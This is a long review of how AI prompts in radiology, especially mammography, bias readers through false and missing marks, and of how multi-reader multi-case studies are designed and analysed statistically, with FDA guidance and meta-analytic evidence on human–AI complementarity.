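The aided readers were wrong about 61% of the time on both the unmarked cancers and the falsely marked healthy cases. Only a comparison with their own earlier unaided readings shows that they had become much worse on the cancers and somewhat better on the healthy cases.

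### Why false prompts seemed to help

The rise in specificity is surprising, because false prompts should make readers more suspicious of healthy cases. The study's design may partly explain it. Every reader worked unaided first, so any other change between the rounds would look like an effect of the AI. In the second round, readers missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which would also have happened if they had simply become stricter about calling a case positive.

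The equal-variance model gives a rough estimate of how much a stricter threshold could explain. The rise in specificity from 21% to 39% corresponds to a threshold about half a standard deviation higher. The same shift would cut sensitivity on the unmarked cancers from 71% to about 52%, leaving about 13 points of the 32-point drop attributable to the missing marks. If the false prompts made readers slightly more suspicious, the general shift must have been larger, and the missing marks would account for even less of the drop.

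The order of the rounds probably doesn't fully explain the result, though. Two-thirds of the cases were cancers, and readers who noticed this in the first round had reason to recall more readily in the second. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar overall pattern with the same company's software, but its radiologists also read unaided first, so it can't rule out an effect of order.

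Another possible explanation is that low scores on the prompts reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram from the study with three prompts, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. In the *Reader bias* study, Lunit's software counted an examination as positive only at a score of 40 or more. By that standard, the AI's result for this mammogram was negative even though it displayed prompts, so a score of 35 could reasonably reassure a reader who was worried about a patch of tissue.

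If this interpretation is right, the radiologists were following low scores more than resisting false prompts, and software that drew boxes without scores could have the opposite effect. Starting half of the readers with AI would have helped separate the effect of the scores from that of reading order.

Other evidence suggests that readers examine an AI's opinion critically. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a human gave a first opinion before a second reader gave theirs. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI had lower specificity at its chosen threshold.

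### False prompts on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. To avoid the problem of order, they read some scans with AI and the rest without it in the first session, then swapped in the second. Ten scans had at least one false prompt. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

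False prompts raised suspicion in this study, mostly among beginners. The three readers with a year or less of neuroradiology experience gave 30 ratings of falsely marked vessels. They were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 without AI, but in only 7 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. The three board-certified general radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three neuroradiologists were certain 19 times both with and without AI.

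The beginners also gained the most. With AI, they found every aneurysm, up from 69%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and take a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% from earlier research on such software. At those rates, the AI would raise about nine false alarms for every aneurysm it found. Even if readers followed only a few of them, many healthy people would have unnecessary scans.

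Some of the pressure to follow a prompt is legal. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, in case they were later sued. Their concern has some basis, since *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

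The study didn't test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of its readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about misses. That assumption could be dangerous, given how much the performance of Taib's readers dropped on unmarked cancers despite their long experience. Experience may protect better against false prompts than against missing ones, because an expert can examine and reject a prompt but has nothing in particular to check on an unmarked image. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety.

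Some of that trust is rational, because the absence of a mark is evidence against cancer. Even a reader who gives that evidence the right weight will miss some unmarked cancers because of it, so an error of omission doesn't prove the reader was careless.

### How marks redirect the eyes

Eye tracking can help show whether readers fail to look at an unmarked cancer or look at it and dismiss it. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Mean AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI support, in cases that were not selected for the AI's errors. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although either change could be due to chance.

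With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the cancers instead of 4.4. They did not reach the cancers any sooner, so the benefit seems to have come from closer inspection. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores reassured radiologists and high ones prompted a second look.

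The same shift of attention can do harm if the cancer is in the part of the breast that readers inspect less with AI. In Taib's study, on cancers the AI did not mark, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On cases the AI marked falsely, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), correct AI output did not change how readers looked at the mammograms.

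These reductions of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain why readers missed almost half of the unmarked cancers they had previously found. Many readers probably still saw the suspicious area and decided against recall. The *Reader bias* study supports this explanation. When its radiologists switched from positive to negative with AI, 161 of the 168 switches were on examinations they had rated BI-RADS 3, the mildest level of suspicion that led to a recall. They were also more likely to abandon vague signs, such as distorted or asymmetrical tissue, than calcifications. If doubt about a visible finding is the main problem, telling readers to search more thoroughly will only partly solve it.

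### Weighing the losses against the gains

An AI that makes readers miss some unmarked cancers can still raise their overall sensitivity, if it helps them enough with the cancers it marks. The gain needed to break even is:

loss on unmarked cancers × (1 − AI sensitivity) / AI sensitivity

If the loss is 32 points and the AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers, readers find 3.2 fewer of the 10 unmarked cancers. To break even, they must find 3.2 more of the 90 marked ones, a gain of 3.6 points. The last column of the table uses a loss of 13 points, the part of Taib's result that the rough calculation above did not attribute to a stricter threshold.

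| AI sensitivity | Unmarked cancers per 100 | Gain needed on marked cancers if the loss is 32 points | Gain needed if the loss is 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 20 | 8.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 70% | 30 | 13.7 points | 5.6 points |

A gain of 3.6 points looks achievable if readers have room to improve. If they already find 95% of the cancers that the AI marks, they can gain at most 5 points on those cancers. With an AI of 80% sensitivity, that would not offset a 32-point loss on the cancers it misses.

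The 32 points come from 14 selected cancers, so they are not an estimate for routine screening. Taib's readers found 71% of these cancers unaided. Cancers that an AI misses in practice may also be harder for people to see, and the AI's error can't make readers miss cancers they would have missed anyway. On the other hand, the AI in this study was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, which may have led readers to distrust it. Readers who use a more reliable AI every day might depend on it more.

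The *Reader bias* study allows a rough check on a larger set. Its AI alone flagged 261 of 379 cancers, a sensitivity of 69%, and left 118 unflagged. The paper doesn't report how the radiologists' gains and losses divided between these two groups. In the most extreme case, all 39 cancers they lost were among the 118, and all 16 they gained were among the 261. Their sensitivity would then fall by 33 points on the unflagged cancers, close to Taib's figure, and rise by only 6 points on the flagged ones, when breaking even would take a rise of 15.

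When the AI makes fewer mistakes, the balance between diagnoses it improves and diagnoses it worsens can be very different. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, with the AI's errors left as they occurred. In 477 of these, an incorrect unaided diagnosis became correct with AI. Accuracy fell in 32, and the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 of those. Chance alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction. The 12 cases are 0.2% of all the readings, including those where the AI was right, so this figure doesn't measure how often pathologists are misled when the AI is wrong.

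Taib's team recommends that manufacturers choose thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, since readers may dismiss false prompts. The team also recommends not increasing the number of prompts, but these aims conflict for any one AI because lowering its threshold adds prompts. The readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

Readers may also trust a more sensitive AI more, and so miss a larger share of the cancers it leaves unmarked. If sensitivity rose from 80% to 90%, the AI would leave 10 cancers per 100 unmarked instead of 20. But if the drop in readers' detection rate on those cancers doubled from 32 to 64 percentage points, they would still miss an extra 6.4 cancers per 100.

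### Showing the AI's confidence

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the AI is in each output (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Readers who knew the AI was unsure might rely more on their own judgement.

Existing tests give little support to simply displaying a number. Dusunceli Atman's junior residents saw a percentage with every case and still followed the AI when it was wrong. The scores on Taib's prompts may have helped readers dismiss false alarms, but they couldn't help with a cancer the AI hadn't marked, because readers saw no score for it. The AI can also give a wrong answer with high confidence.

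A measure of how reliable the AI is on a particular case might be more useful than its estimate of cancer risk. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system, which researchers presented in December 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. Neither figure measures whether readers follow fewer of the AI's wrong outputs. A negative predictive value of 94.6% would be poor in ordinary screening, where calling every woman healthy is right about 99% of the time, so the test cases probably included many cancers.

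*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also recommends confidence measures after finding that AI could lead pathologists into serious errors, with young pathologists most at risk. It adds that a dedicated long-term study would be needed to learn how these measures affect trainees.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the areas of an image that most influenced the AI's output, which in theory lets readers notice when the AI has reacted to the wrong thing. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this in 2026 with six breast radiologists and 200 mammography examinations, half of them malignant. The radiologists read the examinations unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps, at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

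According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision followed altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). With heatmaps, the rate was 32 of 180 (17.8%). It fell most for the least experienced pair of readers, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but the design favours the heatmaps. Readers saw them in the last phase, after they had already seen the AI's mistakes once, so some of the improvement may reflect growing distrust. The recommendations were also altered, and if the heatmaps still came from the unaltered AI, they would have contradicted the false advice and helped to expose it. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap shows the evidence for that mistake, which may make the mistake more convincing.

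Readers in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong advice even though the interface could also display a heatmap. Sánchez notes that explanations like heatmaps only approximate what the model computed, and that different methods can explain the same output in contradictory ways. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises residents to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again and never as reassurance.

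### Reading before seeing the AI

Pesapane also advises residents to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output, so that they don't anchor on its answer. His own study tested a similar approach. For half of the altered cases, readers made a first decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. They changed a correct first decision towards the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). When the recommendation came first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of readings. The difference is four readings out of 180, which could easily be due to chance.

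The two percentages measure slightly different behaviour, since only readers who were right at first could be led away from a correct answer. Even so, recording a first opinion didn't stop readers from abandoning it. Heatmaps helped just as much in this arrangement, reducing the rate to 17.2%.

Delaying the AI's output could still work better against errors of omission. Readers would search the whole image before any marks could narrow their search. They may also stay in practice at reading without AI, a skill that could fade over months of use. Pesapane's study doesn't test this because it altered categories and did not remove marks. Gommers and colleagues are running further reader studies to compare showing AI information as soon as a case opens with showing it only on request.

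### Training and accountability

There is little evidence that warning readers about automation bias works. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either a language model's normal suggestions or suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not make them immune. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

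Clinical training has better support. Senior residents and neuroradiologists resisted wrong advice that misled beginners, but experience was not randomly assigned, so they may also differ from beginners in other ways, such as confidence. Beginners might do better to learn the task before relying on the software, but Taib's results suggest that they would still miss some cancers the software did not mark.

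Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. Judging by the comments from Kim's readers, this could backfire, because a radiologist who fears blame for overruling the AI has a reason to follow its prompts even when they look wrong.

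## How reader studies are designed and analysed

Most of the evidence on aided reading comes from multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, in which several readers interpret a set of past cases with and without AI. For example, ten radiologists can all read the same 80 cancers, mixed with 80 healthy cases, under both conditions. A study in live practice would be more realistic, but at a prevalence of 1% it would need about 8,000 patients to include 80 cancers, and only one or two radiologists would normally read each examination. The MRMC setting is artificial, and much of the design work goes into limiting the resulting errors.

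### Choosing cases and readers

The cases should resemble the patients doctors will use the AI on. In its guidance on reader studies, the FDA suggests collecting cases from consecutive patients who meet set criteria. Researchers may add diseased cases, which is known as enrichment. They may also run a "stress test" with harder cases, but if the AI helps most with hard cases, a stress test will exaggerate its average benefit. The stroke MRI study included many small or early strokes, so it was close to a stress test.

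The FDA advises against choosing cases according to how the AI performs on them. Otherwise a developer could fill a study with cases the AI gets right.

Readers also need to be chosen carefully. Five radiologists from one clinic may share the same training and habits, and may not represent the people who will use the software. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study meant to generalise to other readers.

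### Fixing the reference standard

A biopsy can confirm cancer, but healthy people rarely have biopsies, so researchers usually rely on follow-up to show that a case was negative. Excluding patients whose disease status was not confirmed causes verification bias. For example, if only patients whom a radiologist suspected of having cancer had biopsies, the study would include few of the cancers that radiologists miss and would overestimate how well unaided readers perform.

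Random mistakes in the reference standard shrink the apparent benefit of AI. Suppose that 5% of the cases labelled diseased are really healthy, and 5% of those labelled healthy are really diseased. A true AUC of A is then measured as 0.9A + 0.05, so a rise from 0.84 to 0.88 appears as a rise from 0.806 to 0.842. Mistakes that the AI shares inflate its apparent benefit. If an AI has learned from experts' labels and a similar panel of experts supplies the reference standard, the errors it repeats are counted as correct. The FDA recommends that people who help set the reference standard not take part as readers.

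### Assigning the readings

In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case under both conditions. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases because it compares the same readers on the same images. The main risk is that readers remember cases or change in some other way between sessions. The FDA recommends a gap, or washout, of at least four weeks.

It also describes a crossover, in which readers see half of the cases with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second. Suppose AI raises the AUC by 0.03, and practice raises it by 0.02 between sessions. If everyone reads unaided first, as in Taib's study, the apparent benefit of AI is 0.05. With a crossover, the apparent benefit is 0.01 for the cases read with AI first and 0.05 for those read with AI second, which average to the correct 0.03.

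A crossover can't remove every effect of order. A reader who first saw a cancer with the AI's mark on it may remember the mark when reading the case unaided weeks later. That would make unaided reading look more accurate than it is and hide part of the AI's benefit.

The sequential design is cheaper and follows the pattern of second reading. Readers give their unaided and aided opinions in one sitting, so the two differ less by chance than readings made weeks apart. But this design tends to favour the AI, because readers give the aided opinion after extra time with the image. Readers who know that help is coming may also make less effort at first, or hold back a doubtful call until they have seen the AI's marks. Bornefalk's argument for a stricter first look implies that holding back can be rational.

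The FDA suggests checking for this by withholding the AI's output for a random share of cases. The reader learns that a case has no AI output only after giving an unaided opinion on it. Even with that safeguard, the sequential design suits only software that acts as a second reader. It can't show how marks affect a search when they are visible from the start.

In some split-plot designs, each reader works under only one condition. This rules out memory effects, but the two groups of readers may differ in skill. Hillis and Schartz calculate that, in one example, a fully crossed study needs 8 readers and 134 cases (2,144 readings), while a study with separate groups needs 20 readers and 135 cases (2,700 readings).

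Researchers can also divide both readers and cases into blocks, so that each reader sees only the cases in their own block, with and without AI. Each reader does less work, but the study needs more cases with a reliable reference standard. The 61-reader prostate study divided the work similarly.

Whatever the design, the FDA wants readers to make an explicit clinical decision about each case as well as rating it. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), for example, readers gave a score and a recall decision for every case.

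### Why readers and cases are both samples

A study's results would be somewhat different with other radiologists or other patients. Five readers who each read 114 cases produce 570 readings, but these readings are not independent. Each reader's habits affect all 114 of their readings, and one misleading image can lead all five readers to make an error.

Hillis and Schartz show how much this matters with data from a study of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Five radiologists compared two kinds of MRI in 114 patients, 45 of whom had a dissection. The mean AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, with a p-value of 0.0517. Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many cases a new study with five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05:

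| What the conclusions apply to | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Similar readers and similar patients | 213 |
| These five readers and similar patients | 126 |
| Similar readers and these patients only | 166 |

The smaller studies are cheaper because they answer narrower questions. A hospital considering buying an AI wants to know how the AI will affect its own radiologists and future patients. Neither group took part in the study, so the analysis has to treat both readers and cases as random samples.

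### The Obuchowski–Rockette test

The Obuchowski–Rockette method is one of the most widely used ways to do this. It starts with a separate AUC for each reader under each condition, and describes the AUC of reader j under condition i as a sum:

AUC = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall mean, and τᵢ is the average effect of the condition, here reading with or without AI.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse this reader is than the average reader. Its variance is σ²_R.
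- (τR)ᵢⱼ allows some readers to gain more from AI than others. Its variance is σ²_TR.
- εᵢⱼ is the error due to the particular cases and to the reader's own inconsistency. Its variance is σ²_ε.

The errors are correlated because the readers all see the same cases. Three covariances describe how far two AUCs err together:

- Cov1 is for the same reader under different conditions.
- Cov2 is for different readers under the same condition.
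- Cov3 is for different readers under different conditions.

Researchers often estimate σ²_ε and the covariances with the jackknife. They leave out each case in turn and recalculate every AUC from the remaining cases. AUCs that rise and fall together across these recalculations have a high covariance.

Let r be the number of readers, dⱼ the gain in reader j's AUC with AI, and d the average gain. The test statistic is:

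F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + r × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

where

- MS(T) = r × d² / 2
- MS(TR) = sum of (dⱼ − d)² / [2(r − 1)]

If the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is negative, the analysis replaces it with zero.

The numerator grows with the average gain, and the denominator measures how large a gain could arise by chance. Within the denominator, MS(TR) measures how much the gain differs between readers. If the case set happens to include many cancers that this AI marks well, all the readers will gain together, and comparing readers with one another won't show this. The term with Cov2 − Cov3 accounts for this shared effect of the case set.

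Researchers compare F with an F distribution that has 1 and (r − 1) × [bottom of the fraction / MS(TR)]² degrees of freedom.

### A worked example

Suppose five readers have these AUCs:

| Reader | Unaided | Aided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

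For the error terms, we can use rounded values from the aortic study: σ²_ε = 0.00080, Cov1 = 0.00034, Cov2 = 0.00034 and Cov3 = 0.00024.

- MS(T) = 5 × 0.04² / 2 = 0.0040
- MS(TR) = (0.02² + 0.02² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.01²) / 8 = 0.000425
- Bottom of the fraction = 0.000425 + 5 × 0.00010 = 0.000925
- F = 0.0040 / 0.000925 = 4.3, with 1 and 19 degrees of freedom

The p-value is 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 0 to 0.08, so the data are as compatible with a large benefit as with none. It would be wrong to report that the AI "had no effect".

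Analyses that account for fewer sources of variation would make the same result statistically significant. A paired t-test on the five readers' gains ignores chance variation in which cases were sampled, and gives a p-value of 0.037. An analysis that treats these five readers as the only ones of interest gives 0.031. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can therefore turn a borderline finding into a significant one.

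The example also shows why individual readers' gains need cautious interpretation. Reader 3 gained 0.08 and Reader 4 only 0.01, but chance could explain most of the spread in gains across readers. If all readers truly benefited equally, we would expect MS(TR) to be σ²_ε − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3, or 0.00036, and the observed value is 0.000425.

### How many readers and cases

The variance of the average gain shows what a larger study can achieve:

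(2/r) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

Adding cases reduces σ²_ε and the covariances, but not σ²_TR, because real differences between readers remain however many cases they read. Adding readers reduces the effect of those differences, but not the variation that comes from which cases were sampled. In the aortic example, the study would need more than 2,000 cases with three readers, 213 with five, 170 with six and 134 with eight. Adding a few readers to a small panel can greatly reduce the number of cases needed.

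Hillis and Schartz recommend planning a study around the smallest gain that would matter to patients. A study that can reliably detect only gains of 0.05 or more may well miss an AI that offers a worthwhile gain of 0.03. When the AI is meant to save time, researchers can instead test for non-inferiority, which means showing that aided readers are not worse than unaided readers by more than a chosen margin.

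The free R package *MRMCaov*, available on R-universe, analyses fully crossed and split designs. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) used it for the related Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, which gives the same result as Obuchowski–Rockette with the jackknife in a fully crossed study.

### When readers must also find the lesion

An ordinary ROC analysis scores only whether the reader called the case positive. If a reader misses a cancer in a woman's left breast but recalls her because of a harmless shadow in the right, the analysis counts the call as correct. Suppose an unaided reader calls 8 of 10 cancers positive but points to the wrong place in 2 of those 8. With AI, the reader again calls 8 positive and points to the right place in all of them. If location doesn't count, sensitivity is 80% with or without AI. If it does, sensitivity rises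 from 60% to 80% with AI.

Researchers can include lesion location in several ways. They can divide each image into regions and ask the reader to rate each one. In a localization ROC (LROC) study, the reader marks the single most suspicious spot, and a diseased case counts as found only if the mark is in the correct place. In a free-response ROC (FROC) study, the reader marks and rates as many spots as they like. The FROC curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case.

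The average number of false marks per case has no upper limit, so the area under an FROC curve has no natural scale. A common alternative is the probability that a reader rates a lesion higher than the highest-rated false mark on a healthy case. This measure can replace the AUC in the Obuchowski–Rockette test. A patient with three lesions still counts as one case, so the jackknife has to remove all three lesions together.

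Researchers must also decide how close a reader's mark must be to a lesion to count as finding it. If any overlap counts, a reader who draws a box around half a lung gets credit for most of the nodules in it. Under a very strict rule, a reader who copies the AI's outline may score better than one who clicks roughly on the same nodule, although both have found it. The FDA therefore asks companies to describe the scoring rule and commit to it before the study begins.

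### How researchers do it in practice

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 MRMC studies of AI for chest X-rays, CT and MRI. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 cases, and on average 49% of the cases were cancers. The smallest used 28 cases. The review contains no mammography studies, although *AI in breast imaging* (Kozegar and Bao) found 47 eligible reader studies of breast imaging.

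Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, and rated the concern as high in four of them. The main problem was the order of the readings. Four studies let readers revise their unaided answers as soon as they saw the AI's output, and four didn't report any protection against memory effects. Most of the others had a washout period of between one week and six months, but in one it lasted only two to six hours.

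For 23 of the studies, the review could combine sensitivity and specificity:

| | Unaided (95% confidence interval) | Aided (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.67 (0.58–0.74) | 0.79 (0.71–0.88) |
| Specificity | 0.82 (0.75–0.88) | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |

Both figures rose, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues describe the overall difference as not statistically significant, but their comparison was a weak test. Only two studies gave confidence intervals for the difference between aided and unaided reading, so the review had to compare two separate averages. That comparison doesn't use the main strength of an MRMC study, which is that the same people read the same cases with and without AI.

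The size of the average gain is harder to interpret because it combines results from different cancers, scanners and AI systems, and only one of the 23 studies clearly stated its threshold. In one study, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, a task usually done by head and neck specialists. With AI, their specificity rose from 0.48 to 0.96. Another study used 52 oesophageal cancers, each of which the hospital's radiologists had missed at first. Such results show what AI can do in difficult conditions, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps in routine work.

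The review also gives a rough check on order effects. When the seven studies that had no washout or didn't report the order of readings are excluded, sensitivity rose from 0.61 to 0.74 with AI assistance, a gain of 13 points compared with 12 in the full set. So the weaker designs don't seem to have inflated the average, although the tasks differed so much between studies that a modest bias could go unnoticed.

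### Enriched cases and laboratory reading

When half the cases are cancers, readers have good reason to become more suspicious. In the equal-variance model, raising the prevalence from 1% to 50% lowers the best threshold for a reader with d′ = 1.5 by 3.1 standard deviations, if missed cancers and false alarms remain as harmful as before. Real readers probably adjust less, because they don't know the exact prevalence and keep their usual habits.

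In the *Reader bias* study of mammography, specificity was 67% for the unaided radiologists and 98% for the original screening radiologists. This gap corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations in the same model. Enrichment may not be the only cause, since readers in a laboratory don't have to deal with the consequences of a false alarm.

Because of this shift, a laboratory study can give the wrong direction for a change in threshold, as well as the wrong size. In that study, specificity rose by 19 points with AI, but radiologists who already have a specificity of 98% can gain at most 2 points. They also miss more cancers than the laboratory readers did, which leaves the AI more room to raise sensitivity.

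Enrichment also changes how far readers should trust the AI. If half the cases are cancers and the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 84%, then 84% of the cases it marks are cancers, as are 16% of the cases it leaves unmarked. At a prevalence of 1%, only 5% of marked cases and 0.2% of unmarked cases are cancers. A reader who learns to trust the AI's marks in the laboratory would see many more false marks in practice, and would have less reason to keep searching unmarked cases.

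The AUC avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on where a reader sets the threshold. But the FDA warns that the AUC can still be biased if readers notice the high prevalence and change how they read. Readers in laboratory studies may also perform worse without AI than doctors do in routine practice, as the mostly trainee readers in the stroke study did, and this leaves more room for AI to help.

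### Cases the AI has already seen

If the AI learned from some of the test cases, its marks will be more accurate on them than on new patients, and the study will overestimate how much the AI helps readers. The FDA therefore wants test cases to be independent of those used to develop the AI.

Repeatedly testing on the same cases causes a subtler version of the problem. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of an AI, each with a true AUC of 0.85, on the same 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases. Each measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors in any two of these measurements have a correlation of 0.5, the highest of the ten will average about 0.88. This apparent improvement is due entirely to chance, yet it is as large as the gain from AI in many reader studies. Choosing the AI's threshold after seeing the results adds to the bias.

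The FDA discourages companies from reusing test cases. It advises those that reuse them anyway to draw the cases at random from a growing database, limit how often each case is used, recruit new readers and withhold detailed results from the algorithm's developers.

### Missing comparisons and rare errors

A study that reports only unaided and aided reading can show that AI helped, but not whether readers made good use of it. In the brain tumour study, radiologists became more accurate with AI, but the AI alone was more accurate still. Comparing aided readers with the AI alone takes little extra work, because researchers already have the AI's output for every case.

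The harm from the AI's mistakes is much harder to measure. In a typical study with 80 cancers, an AI with 90% sensitivity misses 8. Suppose unaided readers would find 4 of those 8, but overlook a third of the 4 when using the AI because it didn't mark them. Each reader then misses 1.3 more cancers on average, which lowers overall sensitivity by less than 2 percentage points. A gain on the other 72 cancers can easily hide that loss, and 8 cancers are too few to measure it precisely on their own.

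Taib's team solved this by selecting cases that the AI got wrong, which the FDA advises against for studies that support a company's application. Both positions make sense, because estimating the average benefit requires a representative set of cases, while estimating how much each AI error harms readers' accuracy requires a set rich in those errors. Researchers could run both kinds of study and weight the result from the error-rich set by how often the AI makes such errors in practice.

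### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA's September 2022 guidance on reader studies is not binding. It covers software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, but not software intended only to diagnose them or to prioritize cases for review. But a binding regulation requires the makers of many such products to show that their software improves readers' performance. Most makers apply through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

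Companies should set out their hypotheses, main measures, numbers of readers and cases, and statistical analysis in advance. The FDA recommends including a measure from the ROC family in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it. The confidence intervals should reflect variation between readers and between cases, and uncertainty in the reference standard where that matters. Companies should also report results for relevant subgroups, such as small lesions or particular scanners. A separate FDA document, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), covers tests of the AI alone.

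In October 2025, the FDA received a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from this review before sale, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists concerns including uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already on the market. The FDA also said that a company with one cleared device may still lack the skills to develop the next one well.

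Researchers can report their studies using checklists such as CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging. Zhao and colleagues found that the 34 cancer studies met on average 66% of its criteria on dividing the data and 31% of those on training the AI. Some of these items matter less for a reader study than for a paper that introduces a new algorithm. But without a clear account of how the data were divided, nobody outside the team can check whether the test cases were also used to develop the AI.

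Zhao and colleagues also want researchers to state and justify the threshold in every study, and to give a confidence interval for the difference between aided and unaided reading. Hillis and Schartz ask authors to say whether their conclusions extend to other readers, other patients or both. They would also like authors to publish all the variance and covariance estimates, which few papers include but other researchers need to plan studies of the right size.

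## Whether reader and AI together beat either alone

To find out whether patients would do better with the AI's answer alone, researchers need to add a third arm to the reader study, scoring the AI's own output on the same cases that readers interpret with and without its help.

Suppose radiologists have an AUC of 0.80 unaided and 0.86 with AI. If the AI alone has an AUC of 0.90 on the same cases, radiologists with AI do better than unaided radiologists but worse than the AI alone, which is augmentation only. If the AI alone has an AUC of 0.83, radiologists with AI do better than either alone, which is complementarity. A two-arm study comparing radiologists with and without AI would show the same improvement in both situations, because it doesn't measure the AI alone.

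The test for complementarity is slightly too strict when reader and AI are about equally good. Suppose both have a true AUC of 0.85, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. If the measurement errors are independent, the higher of the two measured AUCs will average about 0.87. A pair with a true AUC of 0.86 would then tend to measure below that, even though it is better than either alone.

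### Two meta-analyses across many tasks

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) present a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. The October 26, 2026 version covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61, from 1,955 effect sizes). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

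Results varied widely between experiments. Removing the outliers reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

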